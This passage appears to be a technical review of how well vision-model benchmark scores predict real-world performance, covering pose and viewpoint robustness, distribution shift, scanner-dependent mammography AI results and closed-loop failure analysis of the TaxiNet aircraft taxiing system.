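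Guessing gives 50 percent in this task. If a network recognises a share k of the objects and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 67.1 percent corresponds to recognising only 34 percent of the objects. The test was also somewhat unfair to networks, because the researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated images because they had fooled another network, EfficientNet. On the rest, the five networks scored 80.0 percent, still well below people's nearly perfect score.

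Among the general vision-language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5 percent on rotated objects, GPT-4o scored 84.8 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 percent, almost the same as people. Gemini's result is the best evidence that near-complete invariance to pose is possible, but it comes from fewer than 100 rotated images with two possible answers each. Finding an object in a street without a list of names is a harder task.

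In the same experiment, people's tolerance of rotation depended on viewing time. When they saw an object for 150 milliseconds, their accuracy was 98 percent if it was upright and 88.4 percent if it was rotated. At 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to 69.8 percent, about the same as the networks'. Testers will therefore conclude that people can tolerate these rotations if they show each image for two seconds, but not if they show it briefly. Anyone who uses a human limit for viewpoint has to justify the viewing time, and the time a driver has would be a sensible choice.

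Some viewpoints hide what any observer would need to recognise an object, so a viewpoint requirement has to exclude them. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), which examines nine backbones, gives the example of a painting seen from an angle that hides what is on it. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, people recognised almost every rotated object, so hidden information can't explain the networks' failures there.

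### The factors compared

All losses in this table are in percentage points unless stated otherwise:

| Factor | Study and design | Accuracy before and after | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pose | Ibrahim and colleagues: rendered objects, 11 retrained networks | 82.7 → 32.7 | 50.0 |
| Pose | Ollikka and colleagues: rendered objects, two choices, five networks | 99.6 → 67.1 | 32.5 |
| Pose | Same test, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 → 97.7 | 2.3 |
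| Viewpoint | Agarwal and colleagues: edited photographs, 18 models | 59.0 → 29.7 | 29.3 |
| Size | Agarwal and colleagues: same design | 59.0 → 31.1 | 27.9 |
| Size | Ibrahim and colleagues: same design | 82.7 → 62.5 | 20.2 |
| Background | Ibrahim and colleagues: same design | 82.7 → 60.6 | 22.1 |
| Position | Ibrahim and colleagues: same design | 82.7 → 76.3 | 6.4 |
| Light colour | Ibrahim and colleagues: same design | 82.7 → 79.5 | 3.2 |
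| Exposure | Kotseruba and Tsotsos: real photographs, 23 classifiers | ImageNet → all exposures | 10–50% for 21 of 23 |

Pose and viewpoint still cause the largest loss. Agarwal and colleagues call size the most challenging change, but in their figures 12 of the 18 models did worse on viewpoint than on size. The exposure row isn't directly comparable with the others because it also includes the effect of switching from ImageNet to new objects.

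These losses depend on the range of change each researcher chose. A car's camera normally records pedestrians upright and from about the same height. When Ollikka and colleagues rotated objects by only 10 degrees, the five networks scored between 91 and 100 percent. A network can therefore lose 50 points over all poses but only a few over the poses a car usually meets. Unusual poses still matter, because a car must also stop for a fallen cyclist or a lorry on its side.

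### What rendered images get wrong

Rendering is the only practical way to turn a lorry through 101 angles without changing anything else, but it can exaggerate the loss in accuracy. Models learn mostly from photographs, so they may recognise rendered objects less well from any angle. Without further training, CLIP recognised only 30.1 percent of the rendered objects in the seven-million-image set, even in standard views. Subtracting the score on standard views corrects for this only if rendering lowers accuracy equally in every pose.

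A pasted background causes a similar problem. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found that the accuracy of 35 models fell steadily as backgrounds became less related to the object. If a render shows a sofa in the sky, some of the error comes from the background. Ollikka and colleagues tested networks on renders without backgrounds, and the networks did almost perfectly when the objects were upright, so neither problem explains much of their loss of accuracy.

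Tests on rendered images can also make models look better than they are, because renders leave out clutter, dirt and sensor noise. *PoseBench* (2026) measures how well backbones represent an object's pose, on a scale where 1 is perfect. DINOv3 scored 0.912 on rendered images and 0.692 on real ones, and all ten families of backbones scored at least 21 percent lower on real images. Representing pose is different from recognising an object in any pose, but the drop is a good reason to repeat part of any rendered test with real photographs.

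### Two factors at once

Distance and darkness both reduce the light a camera collects from a pedestrian. At twice the distance, she covers a quarter as many pixels, each about as bright as before, so the camera collects a quarter of the light from her, the same as if the lighting were cut by two stops. If shot noise were the only problem, a detector that could just detect her at 25 m with the lighting cut by four stops could tolerate a cut of only two stops at 50 m. An approver who tests darkness only at 25 m and distance only in daylight would miss this combined effect.

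Recognition losses are harder to combine. In the averages from Ibrahim and colleagues, accuracy starts at 82.7 percent, and changing pose lowers it by 50 points and changing size by 20. If the losses add, about 12.5 percent accuracy remains when both change. If each factor removes a fixed share of the correct answers, about 25 percent remains. Either rule could be wrong, because one change can make a model more vulnerable to another. Agarwal and colleagues found that new backgrounds alone lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by 24 points, and that then changing the object's size lowered accuracy by another 27 to 29 points in versions of the same network. Background errors also rose, which suggests that the size change made the new backgrounds more harmful.

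*Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tested whether vision-language models use an object's size to judge its distance. The models judged which of two objects was farther away, while the researchers made the farther one larger and the nearer one smaller. Models that relied on size became less accurate as the farther object grew. Further training raised average accuracy, but in two model families it often made the models rely more on size. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed that the model had become more likely to misjudge the distance of a small nearby object, such as a child standing close to a car.

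### What more data and larger models have changed

Models have little left to gain in invariance to the colour of light. CLIP trained on 400 million images lost 1.8 points when the colour changed, and a version trained on 2 billion lost nothing. Scale has also helped models cope with changes in exposure. Every classifier that averaged above 80 percent in the tests by Kotseruba and Tsotsos had at least 200 million parameters and was trained on at least 400 million images. One of the largest still recognised more than 70 percent of the objects in nearly black or nearly white photographs.

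The gains are smaller for background and size. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four networks in two versions, one trained on 1.2 million images and one on 14 million. After retraining, the average loss fell from 21.0 to 16.9 points for background and from 21.2 to 17.9 for size, but only from 50.4 to 47.7 for pose. These differences are uncertain because the scores on standard views appear to be based on one new object per class. The two versions of CLIP, tested without retraining, did about equally poorly when pose changed (16.0 and 15.9 percent correct) and when size changed (18.4 and 18.2 percent).

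Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models. When the viewpoint changed, the best model's accuracy fell 28.5 points, from 65.2 to 36.7 percent, and the worst model's fell 26.1 points, from 47.9 to 21.8 percent. The best model was more accurate from the new viewpoint only because it was more accurate to begin with.

*DINOv3* reports a larger gain on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual places. Accuracy rose from 66.4 percent with DINOv2 to 79.0 percent with DINOv3. Several factors vary at once in these photographs, so the gain can't be credited to viewpoint alone.

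Gemini remains the exception for pose. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that it may have checked each of the two names against the image, as people can, or that it learned from different data. If it did check the names, its advantage may shrink when it isn't given any. The checking would also make a car slower to react.

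## Whether benchmark scores predict performance on new data

The earlier tests changed factors that researchers chose in advance, such as pose, exposure or artificial fog. A detector moved from Phoenix to Oslo has to handle snow and different cars, coats and street lamps all at once, in combinations nobody has simulated. An approver who relies on a benchmark pass mark assumes that a model that passes will also perform well under those conditions.

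Researchers test whether benchmark scores predict performance on new data by collecting new images instead of altering old ones. They want the mix of images to change while the correct answer for any given image stays the same. Li and colleagues write this as a change in P(X), the distribution of images, with no change in P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the image.

### New photographs, places and cameras

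ImageNetV2 is one of the mildest of these tests. Its makers collected new photographs of the same classes by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's original test set. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 78 standard ImageNet models on it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, and all were less accurate than on the original set. People do about equally well on both sets, so a threshold based on human performance would treat the whole drop as a failure of the models.

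Other tests change more about the images. ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Two video sets contain groups of neighbouring frames that look alike to people, and the researchers score each model on the frame it handles worst in each group.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses three datasets from WILDS, a collection whose distribution shifts come from real applications. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test photographs come from locations that are not in the training data. FMoW contains satellite images, with those from 2002 to 2013 used for training and those from 2016 to 2018 for testing, and the score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it is least accurate. Camelyon17 contains slides of lymph node tissue, which the model checks for breast cancer that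 has spread there, and the test slides come from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data.

### Effective robustness

Accuracy on new data has the same problem as the mean corruption error, because a model can score better just by being more accurate in general. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A gets 80 percent right on the ordinary test set and 75 percent on the shifted one, while model B gets 90 and 76 percent. Model B is slightly better on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for model A.

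To separate robustness from accuracy, they plotted the standard models' accuracy on shifted data against their ordinary accuracy and fitted a straight line on the logit scale. The line gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model whose ordinary accuracy is x. Effective robustness is

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

Suppose the fitted line predicts that the shift lowers every logit by 0.6 (an invented value). Model A's predicted logit then falls from 1.39 to 0.79, an accuracy of 68.7 percent. Its actual accuracy is 75 percent, so its effective robustness is +6.3 points. Model B's predicted logit falls from 2.20 to 1.60, an accuracy of 83.2 percent. Its actual accuracy is 76 percent, so its effective robustness is −7.2 points.

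An approver choosing between them for conditions like the shifted set should still pick B, which makes fewer errors there. Effective robustness matters more to researchers, because it shows whether a training method adds anything beyond general accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data when a method is added to the same model. The two measures can give very different results. Models trained to resist an attacker's small pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the video sets, but for ResNet-50 the same kind of training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

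The researchers tested 204 models in 213 conditions. Most methods designed to make models robust did little to improve performance on new photographs. The correlation between a model's effective robustness to artificial corruptions and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one explains about 6 percent of the variation in the other (0.24²). The correlation between resistance to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

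This is a serious problem for a pass mark based on an average over corruptions. Robustness to brightness changes and robustness to Gaussian blur each tracked robustness on new photographs more closely than the average did, although training on those two corruptions gave models little effective robustness on those photographs. Training with artificial distortions did help on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, where one model trained this way reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

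Training on more data was the only method that helped on several natural distribution shifts, but the gains were small. The best network trained on 300 million images reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same images had no effective robustness.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues examined how widely the straight line holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and compared their accuracy on familiar and new data. In this table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that the line explains:

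| Familiar data | New data | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New places, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

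Where the fit was good, a larger network, longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that one reassuring interpretation of such results is that decades of reusing the same benchmarks have not led developers to overfit them. On that view, the lower scores come from differences between the old and new images.

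Miller and colleagues also show how such a line can arise. Imagine that the images of two classes form two round clouds of points, and that a model separates them with a flat boundary. In the new data, the clouds' centres are α times as far apart, each cloud is γ times as wide, and both have moved a little in a random direction. If the model was trained without any information about that direction, and the images have many dimensions, then

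Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a familiar accuracy of 95 percent becomes 0.7 × 1.645 = 1.15 standard deviations, or 87.5 percent. A familiar accuracy of 99 percent becomes 94.8 percent.

The assumptions behind the linear fit suggest where it will fail. One is that the clouds of data points keep their shape. Gaussian noise violates this assumption because it spreads the points equally in all directions, while real images vary far more in some directions than in others. When the researchers gave the noise the same shape as the natural variation in CIFAR-10, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The linear fit may therefore be less reliable for night driving, where sensor noise causes much of the damage, although the corruptions followed straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

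The hospital slides showed no usable linear relationship between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, the level of guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and these differences reduced accuracy much more for some models than for others with the same score at familiar hospitals. Some models that would have passed a 95 percent threshold at the familiar hospitals were therefore useless at the new one.

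### Training sets that already contain the test conditions

CLIP and similar models, trained on huge numbers of captioned images from the web, did far better on these shifts than models trained on ImageNet. Researchers disagreed about why. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the size of the training set, the captions and the training objective as causes, and concluded that the gain came almost entirely from which images the models were trained on. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question.

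Even if CLIP does well on the test because of its training images, varied photographs may have taught it something general, or the training set may already contain the conditions that the test treats as new. An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from the training set and found that CLIP still did well. But millions of other sketches remained, so the result doesn't rule out the second explanation.

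Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole category of renditions from a training set. They labelled 19,000 web images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers. With these they sorted 200 million more images and kept 57 million that were almost certainly natural photographs. They then trained one CLIP model on those and another on 57 million images drawn at random from the full collection, at least 8 percent of which were renditions.

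Two CLIP models, one trained without renditions such as drawings and one trained with them, were about equally accurate on natural photographs, at 39.7 and 37.0 percent respectively. On renditions, the model trained without them scored 17.8 percent and the other scored 39.6 percent. Replacing 13 million of the photographs in the first model's training set with renditions raised its score on renditions to 40.8 percent and hardly changed its score on photographs. So more than half of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings came from training on drawings.

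On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of difficult photographs, the model trained only on natural images still had the same effective robustness as the others. But those test photographs belong to the same broad category as its training images, and the researchers didn't sort the images by darkness, weather or viewpoint. They expect other kinds of shift to behave like renditions, but nobody has yet run the same experiment with every night-time image removed, for example.

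Li and colleagues found the same problem in ImageNet-C. They searched a web-scale training set for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and found many blurred, noisy and foggy pictures. They also used a network's internal features to measure the distance from the web images to each benchmark, which was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own LAION-C, whose distortions hardly ever occur online.

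A developer who needs a detector that works in fog benefits from a training set full of fog, and can trust the resulting high score in fog. But that score doesn't predict how the model will handle a condition missing from its training set. If web-scale models have already been trained on every realistic corruption, as Li and colleagues think likely, a tester who uses public images has to choose between realistic conditions and new ones. Images that were never on the web, such as recordings from a new camera or scans from a hospital's own archive, can provide both.

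### A mammography model in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had such an archive in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They tested a Google model that examines mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in the UK's screening programme. Two people normally read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The model gives each case a score and recommends recall if the score is above a threshold.

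Before the study, the trial's management group decided that the model could be at most five percentage points worse than the first human reader on either sensitivity (the share of cancers found) or specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled). The statistical test also had to rule out a larger loss. Kelly and colleagues call this margin strict compared with those in earlier screening studies.

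A five-point margin is wide. The archive held mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and 2,001 of the women had cancer. A five-point loss in sensitivity would have meant about 100 more missed cancers, and a five-point loss in specificity would have meant about 5,700 more healthy women recalled.

The model did much better than the agreed standard required. It found 54.1 percent of the cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first reader, a difference of about 208 women. Both figures are low because they include cancers that doctors diagnosed up to 39 months later. The model's specificity was 94.3 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the reader, which meant about 1,000 more false alarms.

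Then the researchers connected the system to 12 screening sites in London, where it processed new mammograms from late 2023 to early 2024 without affecting anyone's care. They had set its thresholds on the older data and wanted it to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After about two weeks, it was recalling at least 7 points more than the reader at both services: 11.3 percent of women compared with 3.8 percent at one, and 12.3 percent compared with 5.3 percent at the other.

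The model was as good at telling cancers from healthy tissue on the new mammograms as on the old ones. Kelly and colleagues measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.98 on both. The AUC is the probability that a breast with cancer gets a higher score than one without. If a new scanner adds ten points to every score, the order and the AUC stay the same, but many more healthy women end up above a fixed threshold.

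Raising the thresholds lowered the model's recall rate at both services. At the first, the rate fell to 6.7 percent, which just met the target of being within two points of the reader's 4.7 percent. At the second, where the reader's rate was also 4.7 percent, the model's fell only to 10 percent and missed the target by more than three points.

The researchers blame several changes over the eight years between the two sets of data, including newer scanners, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more cautious about recalling women. The archive already contained one warning, as the model recalled 10.9 percent of women on the newer of two scanners from the same manufacturer, compared with 6.3 percent on the older one. But the newer scanner had produced only 4 percent of the mammograms, so its higher recall rate hardly affected the average.

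The London trial also shows how slowly local evidence on missed cancers accumulates. The false alarms were apparent within two weeks because nearly every woman screened is healthy. After two months and 9,266 women, screening had found only 73 cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring the difference in sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, for each group of women an approver wants to check. Similarly, if a pedestrian detector were used in a new city, needless braking would show up long before a rare kind of miss.

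### One threshold on three scanners

Adjusting the threshold can't help if the model has become worse at ranking the images. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied a commercial model to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of scanner. The model gives a score from 0 to 100. They first chose the best single threshold, 23, and then the best threshold for each scanner:

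| Scanner | Cancers | Found by radiologists | Found by the model, shared threshold | Found by the model, own threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens | 74 | 62 | 67 | 65 (at 37) |
| GE | 21 | 20 | 19 | 19 (at 30) |
| Philips | 35 | 33 | 23 | 27 (at 16) |

With the shared threshold, the model found 84 percent of all cancers but only 66 percent of those on the Philips scanner. Its median score there was 3, compared with 10 on the Siemens. Using a separate threshold for each scanner cut the share of all women flagged from 18.6 to 12.7 percent, but the model still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on the Philips scanner. Blum and colleagues suggest that some scanners may be unsuitable for the model. An executive at the company that makes it said that most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

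The comparison favours the radiologists because it counts every cancer they found, but counts a cancer that both they and the model missed only if it was diagnosed within a year. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same 130 cancers they used to test them, so the figures in the last column are probably slightly too good. Their rule for the best threshold maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which treats a one-point loss in either as equally bad. Someone who started from the consequences of a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall would be unlikely to choose that weighting.

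*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* provides evidence on the other side. It simulated replacing one of the two human readers with a model on 275,900 mammograms, and the results met the non-inferiority standard for every make of scanner and every site. On one make, sensitivity went from 88.8 to 87.5 percent while recalls fell from 9.2 to 7.8 percent. But a person still read every mammogram in the simulation and may have caught cancers that the model missed on an unfamiliar scanner. The result supports using the model alongside a human reader, but it wouldn't justify using the model alone.

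### Carrying a pass mark over to new conditions

If someone has already measured how benchmark accuracy relates to accuracy in the new conditions, an approver can convert the accuracy needed there into a benchmark pass mark. In the example with α = 0.7, a model that needs 95 percent accuracy in the new conditions must score 1.645 / 0.7 = 2.35 standard deviations on the benchmark, or 99.1 percent. An approver who set the benchmark pass mark at 95 percent would accept a model that gets one case in eight wrong in the new conditions.

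Fitting a line that relates benchmark scores to performance in a new place takes labelled images from that place and many models. Anyone who has those images can test a candidate model on them directly, so the line saves work only for later versions, and only if their training data is of the same kind. Wildlife models pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, and a model trained on web-scale data that includes the new conditions can perform better than the line predicts.

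If benchmark accuracy and accuracy on new data have had a close linear relationship under similar shifts, the benchmark can help a developer choose between models even when nobody has measured this particular shift. The model that is more accurate on ImageNet will very probably be more accurate on new photographs of the same kind, but its score doesn't show whether it is good enough. The ranking also means little when good models all score near the top, so the benchmark has to be able to separate them. Among nine models trained on web images, scores on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other tests of this type.

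A benchmark pass mark is misleading when models with the same score perform very differently on new data, as they did on the hospital slides, because those differences can't be seen in the benchmark score. It is also misleading when it depends on a fixed cut-off in the model's output. For example, if a detector reports a pedestrian whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, a new camera could shift its confidence just as the new scanners shifted the cancer scores. An approver should therefore ask for the detection rate at the cut-off used in deployment, measured on images from the deployed camera, as well as a measure like AUC that doesn't depend on the cut-off.

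Some developers of medical models already set thresholds using data from the place where the model will be used. The model in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* had been trained on images from several countries and makes of scanner, but the researchers still tuned and checked its thresholds on past mammograms from the screening service where it would be used before using it on patients. The approval then covers that service and its equipment as they were at the time.

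A model may do worse on images from a different scanner, even one of the same make, if the settings differ from those it was trained on. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked British machines for differences in how they take and process images. A software update to a car's camera could also make a model do worse, even if the hardware stays the same, so an approver should list the image-processing settings in the approval and require a new local test when they change.

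## Whether the vision model's accuracy predicts task success

Testing a car's object detector on images from the car's own camera and city measures how often the detector is right there, but not whether the car stops in time. Anyone who sets a threshold on the vision model alone assumes that a more accurate model makes a safer vehicle. Those who start from the task expect many errors to be harmless and a few to be disastrous. A closed-loop test can settle the disagreement for a particular system, because in that test the model's outputs steer the vehicle and so determine which images the model receives next.

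### How a loop absorbs or amplifies errors

Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of its line and the vision model estimates x + e, where e is the error. At each step the controller corrects a fifth of the estimated offset, so

new offset = x − 0.2 × (x + e) = 0.8x − 0.2e

If e is random and independent at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 m, the errors partly cancel, and the vehicle's offset settles at a standard deviation of 0.33 m. If e is always +0.8 m, the errors don't cancel, and the vehicle ends up driving 0.8 m to the left of its line. The average size of the error is about 0.8 m in both cases, so a test that reports only this average can't be used to distinguish them. Sensor noise tends to cause the first kind of error, while a shadow or a low sun, which looks much the same from frame to frame, causes the second.

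A loop can also make errors grow. Developers usually train a steering network on images taken near the line. A few errors in the same direction can carry the vehicle to a position for which the training set has few images. The network then makes larger errors, which carry the vehicle further away. A test on still images can't reproduce this, because the network's output doesn't affect the next image.

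### TaxiNet in different light and weather

The most thoroughly studied example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these two estimates into a steering command.

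In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system in a flight simulator against Boeing's requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. They varied the time of day, cloud, rain and starting position. Because the aircraft started up to 8 m from the line and up to 30 degrees off course, they gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 m, and it then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The aircraft did so in 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent.

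The researchers then repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

Those errors didn't always increase when there was less light. At 8 am the aircraft did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under cloud. Shortly after noon the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture, and on a clear day it is dark enough to cause the network to make errors. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. If they had averaged the results over the day, cloud could have appeared to make little difference.

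Retraining helped a great deal:

| Network | Met the 1.5 m requirement | Left the runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images of trouble spots | 86% | 0.5% |

The second and third networks perform almost equally on the 1.5 m requirement, but one leaves the runway more than six times as often as the other, so "task success" needs to be defined as carefully as any accuracy threshold. More training data didn't always help. The networks had trouble at an intersection where another runway hides the markings, but when the researchers added images of it to an existing training set and trained further, the success rate fell from 82 to 73 percent. Fremont and colleagues say that even the best network's 14 percent failure rate is too high for a safety-critical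 system, though Boeing never intended this prototype for service.

### The same error in different places

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) looked for every starting position and heading from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway, whose edge they set at 10 m from the centreline. They rendered the camera's view at about a million combinations of position and heading and recorded the steering command for each. Then they worked backwards from the runway's edge to find the states that lead there. This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a run from every state.

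They also calculated which states would be unsafe even with perfect vision, since an aircraft close to the edge and pointing outwards may have no room to turn. Any other unsafe states result from the network's errors.

One group of these lay 110 m along the runway. In the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely in daylight when the marking was covered with a runway-coloured patch. At 190 m the result was reversed, because the network couldn't detect the centreline properly at night.

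Such failures are easy to miss. Random simulation took 145 runs on average to produce the side-marking failure once, so a tester who did 100 random runs would have about a 50% chance of never seeing it.

A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), covered five runways, three times of day and two cloud conditions. On the runway it describes in detail, neither the aircraft's shadow nor cloud made much difference, although shadows had caused many of the failures in the 2020 tests. Its looser limit probably explains some of this, since a 3 m wobble breaks a 1.5 m requirement but not a 10 m one. The network also averages blocks of pixels before it processes the image, which removes much of the difference between clear and cloudy skies.

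The researchers used their map of unsafe states to label images for training a failure detector. They labeled an image dangerous if the aircraft would leave the runway from the corresponding state, regardless of the size of the network's error. The detector identified system failures better than methods based on the network's prediction error or uncertainty.

The size of an error is a poor label because its consequences depend on where the aircraft is. If the network is wrong by 2 m when the aircraft is on the centreline, the aircraft has time to recover. A smaller error near the edge may be fatal if the aircraft is already pointing outwards. An error threshold of 1 m might flag the first error and miss the second. Prediction error still has some use, since the network's largest errors near the runway's edges in the 2022 study occurred in much the same states as the failures.

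### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

Developers routinely produce a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a model gives each answer for each true state. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, showed how to calculate the risk of system failure from one. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, and counted TaxiNet's answers on 11,108 images. These are the results for heading:

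| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A simple model of the taxiing aircraft then replaces the camera and the network with these percentages. At each step, it draws an estimated position and heading at random, using the row for the true state. The controller then steers left, right or straight on, and the aircraft moves to a new state. The run fails if the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

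Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight. Using the published percentages, the controller correctly keeps it straight 61 percent of the time, turns it right 27 percent of the time and turns it left 12 percent of the time. No single wrong turn from here causes a failure. After a wrong turn to the right, the aircraft is right of the centreline and pointing right. The controller then turns it back 76 percent of the time, lets it continue outwards 20 percent of the time, and turns it further right about 3.7 percent of the time, which takes it past 35 degrees and causes a failure. The risk of failure within two moves is roughly 0.27 × 0.037, or 1 percent, even though the network gets the position wrong in 38 percent of images and the heading wrong in 30 percent.

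The risk accumulates over longer runs. The following table multiplies out the published model for four cases. In the second, a check built by the researchers rejects an image if the activity inside the network resembles activity that accompanied large errors in the past, and the system takes another picture. The last two cases are hypothetical and remove one type of error completely:

| Network | Position accuracy | Heading accuracy | Failure within 3 moves | Failure within 10 moves |
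| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As measured | 62.4% | 70.0% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| With the image check | 65.8% | 76.0% | 1.2% | 9% |
| Position always right on the centreline | 68.2% | 70.0% | 3.1% | 16.6% |
| Heading always right when pointing right | 62.4% | 78.6% | under 0.01% | 2.2% |

The third network is more accurate than the first, but it fails more often within three moves and only slightly less often within ten. When the aircraft is on course, the network often estimates that the aircraft is pointing left, which makes the controller turn right. If the network also estimates that the aircraft is right of the centreline, the two errors cancel and the aircraft goes straight on. Correcting only the position error removes this cancellation, so the aircraft turns right.

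The fourth network gains about nine points of heading accuracy and eliminates most of the failures, because it no longer makes the errors that let an aircraft keep drifting. A developer looking only at overall accuracy would see two modest improvements of similar size and couldn't tell which one mattered.

The calculation assumes, as Păsăreanu and colleagues state, that the images are independent samples from conditions that don't change. The image check rejects 17.9 percent of images, so if they were independent, it would reject ten in a row about once in 30 million attempts. But rejected images, like missed pedestrians, are likely to come in runs, which would make ten in a row more common. The percentages also reflect the mix of light and weather in the 11,108 images. An approver who needs a failure probability for dusk should ask for a confusion matrix from dusk images and evidence of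 how long errors last.

### The weakest condition that keeps the aircraft safe

An engineer can work out which outputs any network would have to give for the system to be safe, instead of measuring one network and calculating its risk. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves the network out of the system and lets the estimates take any value. It then searches backwards from the failure states and rules out the estimates that could lead to them. The result is the weakest condition that guarantees safety, so the modelled aircraft stays safe with any network that meets it and can fail with any that doesn't.

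In the simplest version there are three positions and three headings, so the network can give nine different answers. This is how many of them are safe at a given moment:

| True state of the aircraft | Safe answers out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| On the centreline, pointing straight | 9 |
| Right of the centreline, pointing straight | 6 |
| Right of the centreline, pointing right | 3 |

When the aircraft is on the centreline, any network output is acceptable for one step because the aircraft has room to recover. In the last state, the controller must turn left, but the network can misestimate either the position or the heading as long as its output produces that command. A strict accuracy test would penalise these harmless errors and give an error on the centreline the same weight as a dangerous one near the edge.

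Lists like this let a tester use still images again. The researchers prove that the modelled aircraft stays safe if the network's answer is on the safe list for every image. Nobody can check every possible image, but a tester can score a sample against the safe answers instead of the single correct one. This score still measures the vision model alone, but it counts only errors that could endanger the aircraft.

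The researchers also derived a version of the condition that uses only the network's sequence of answers, so a program can monitor it while the aircraft is moving and its true position is unknown. With 101 position bands, this version has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the combined model of controller and aircraft. Over a long enough run, even a fairly accurate network will almost certainly break the condition and trigger the monitor, but the more accurate of the two networks they tested took much longer to do so. Accuracy is therefore still useful because it reduces how often the aircraft has to stop.

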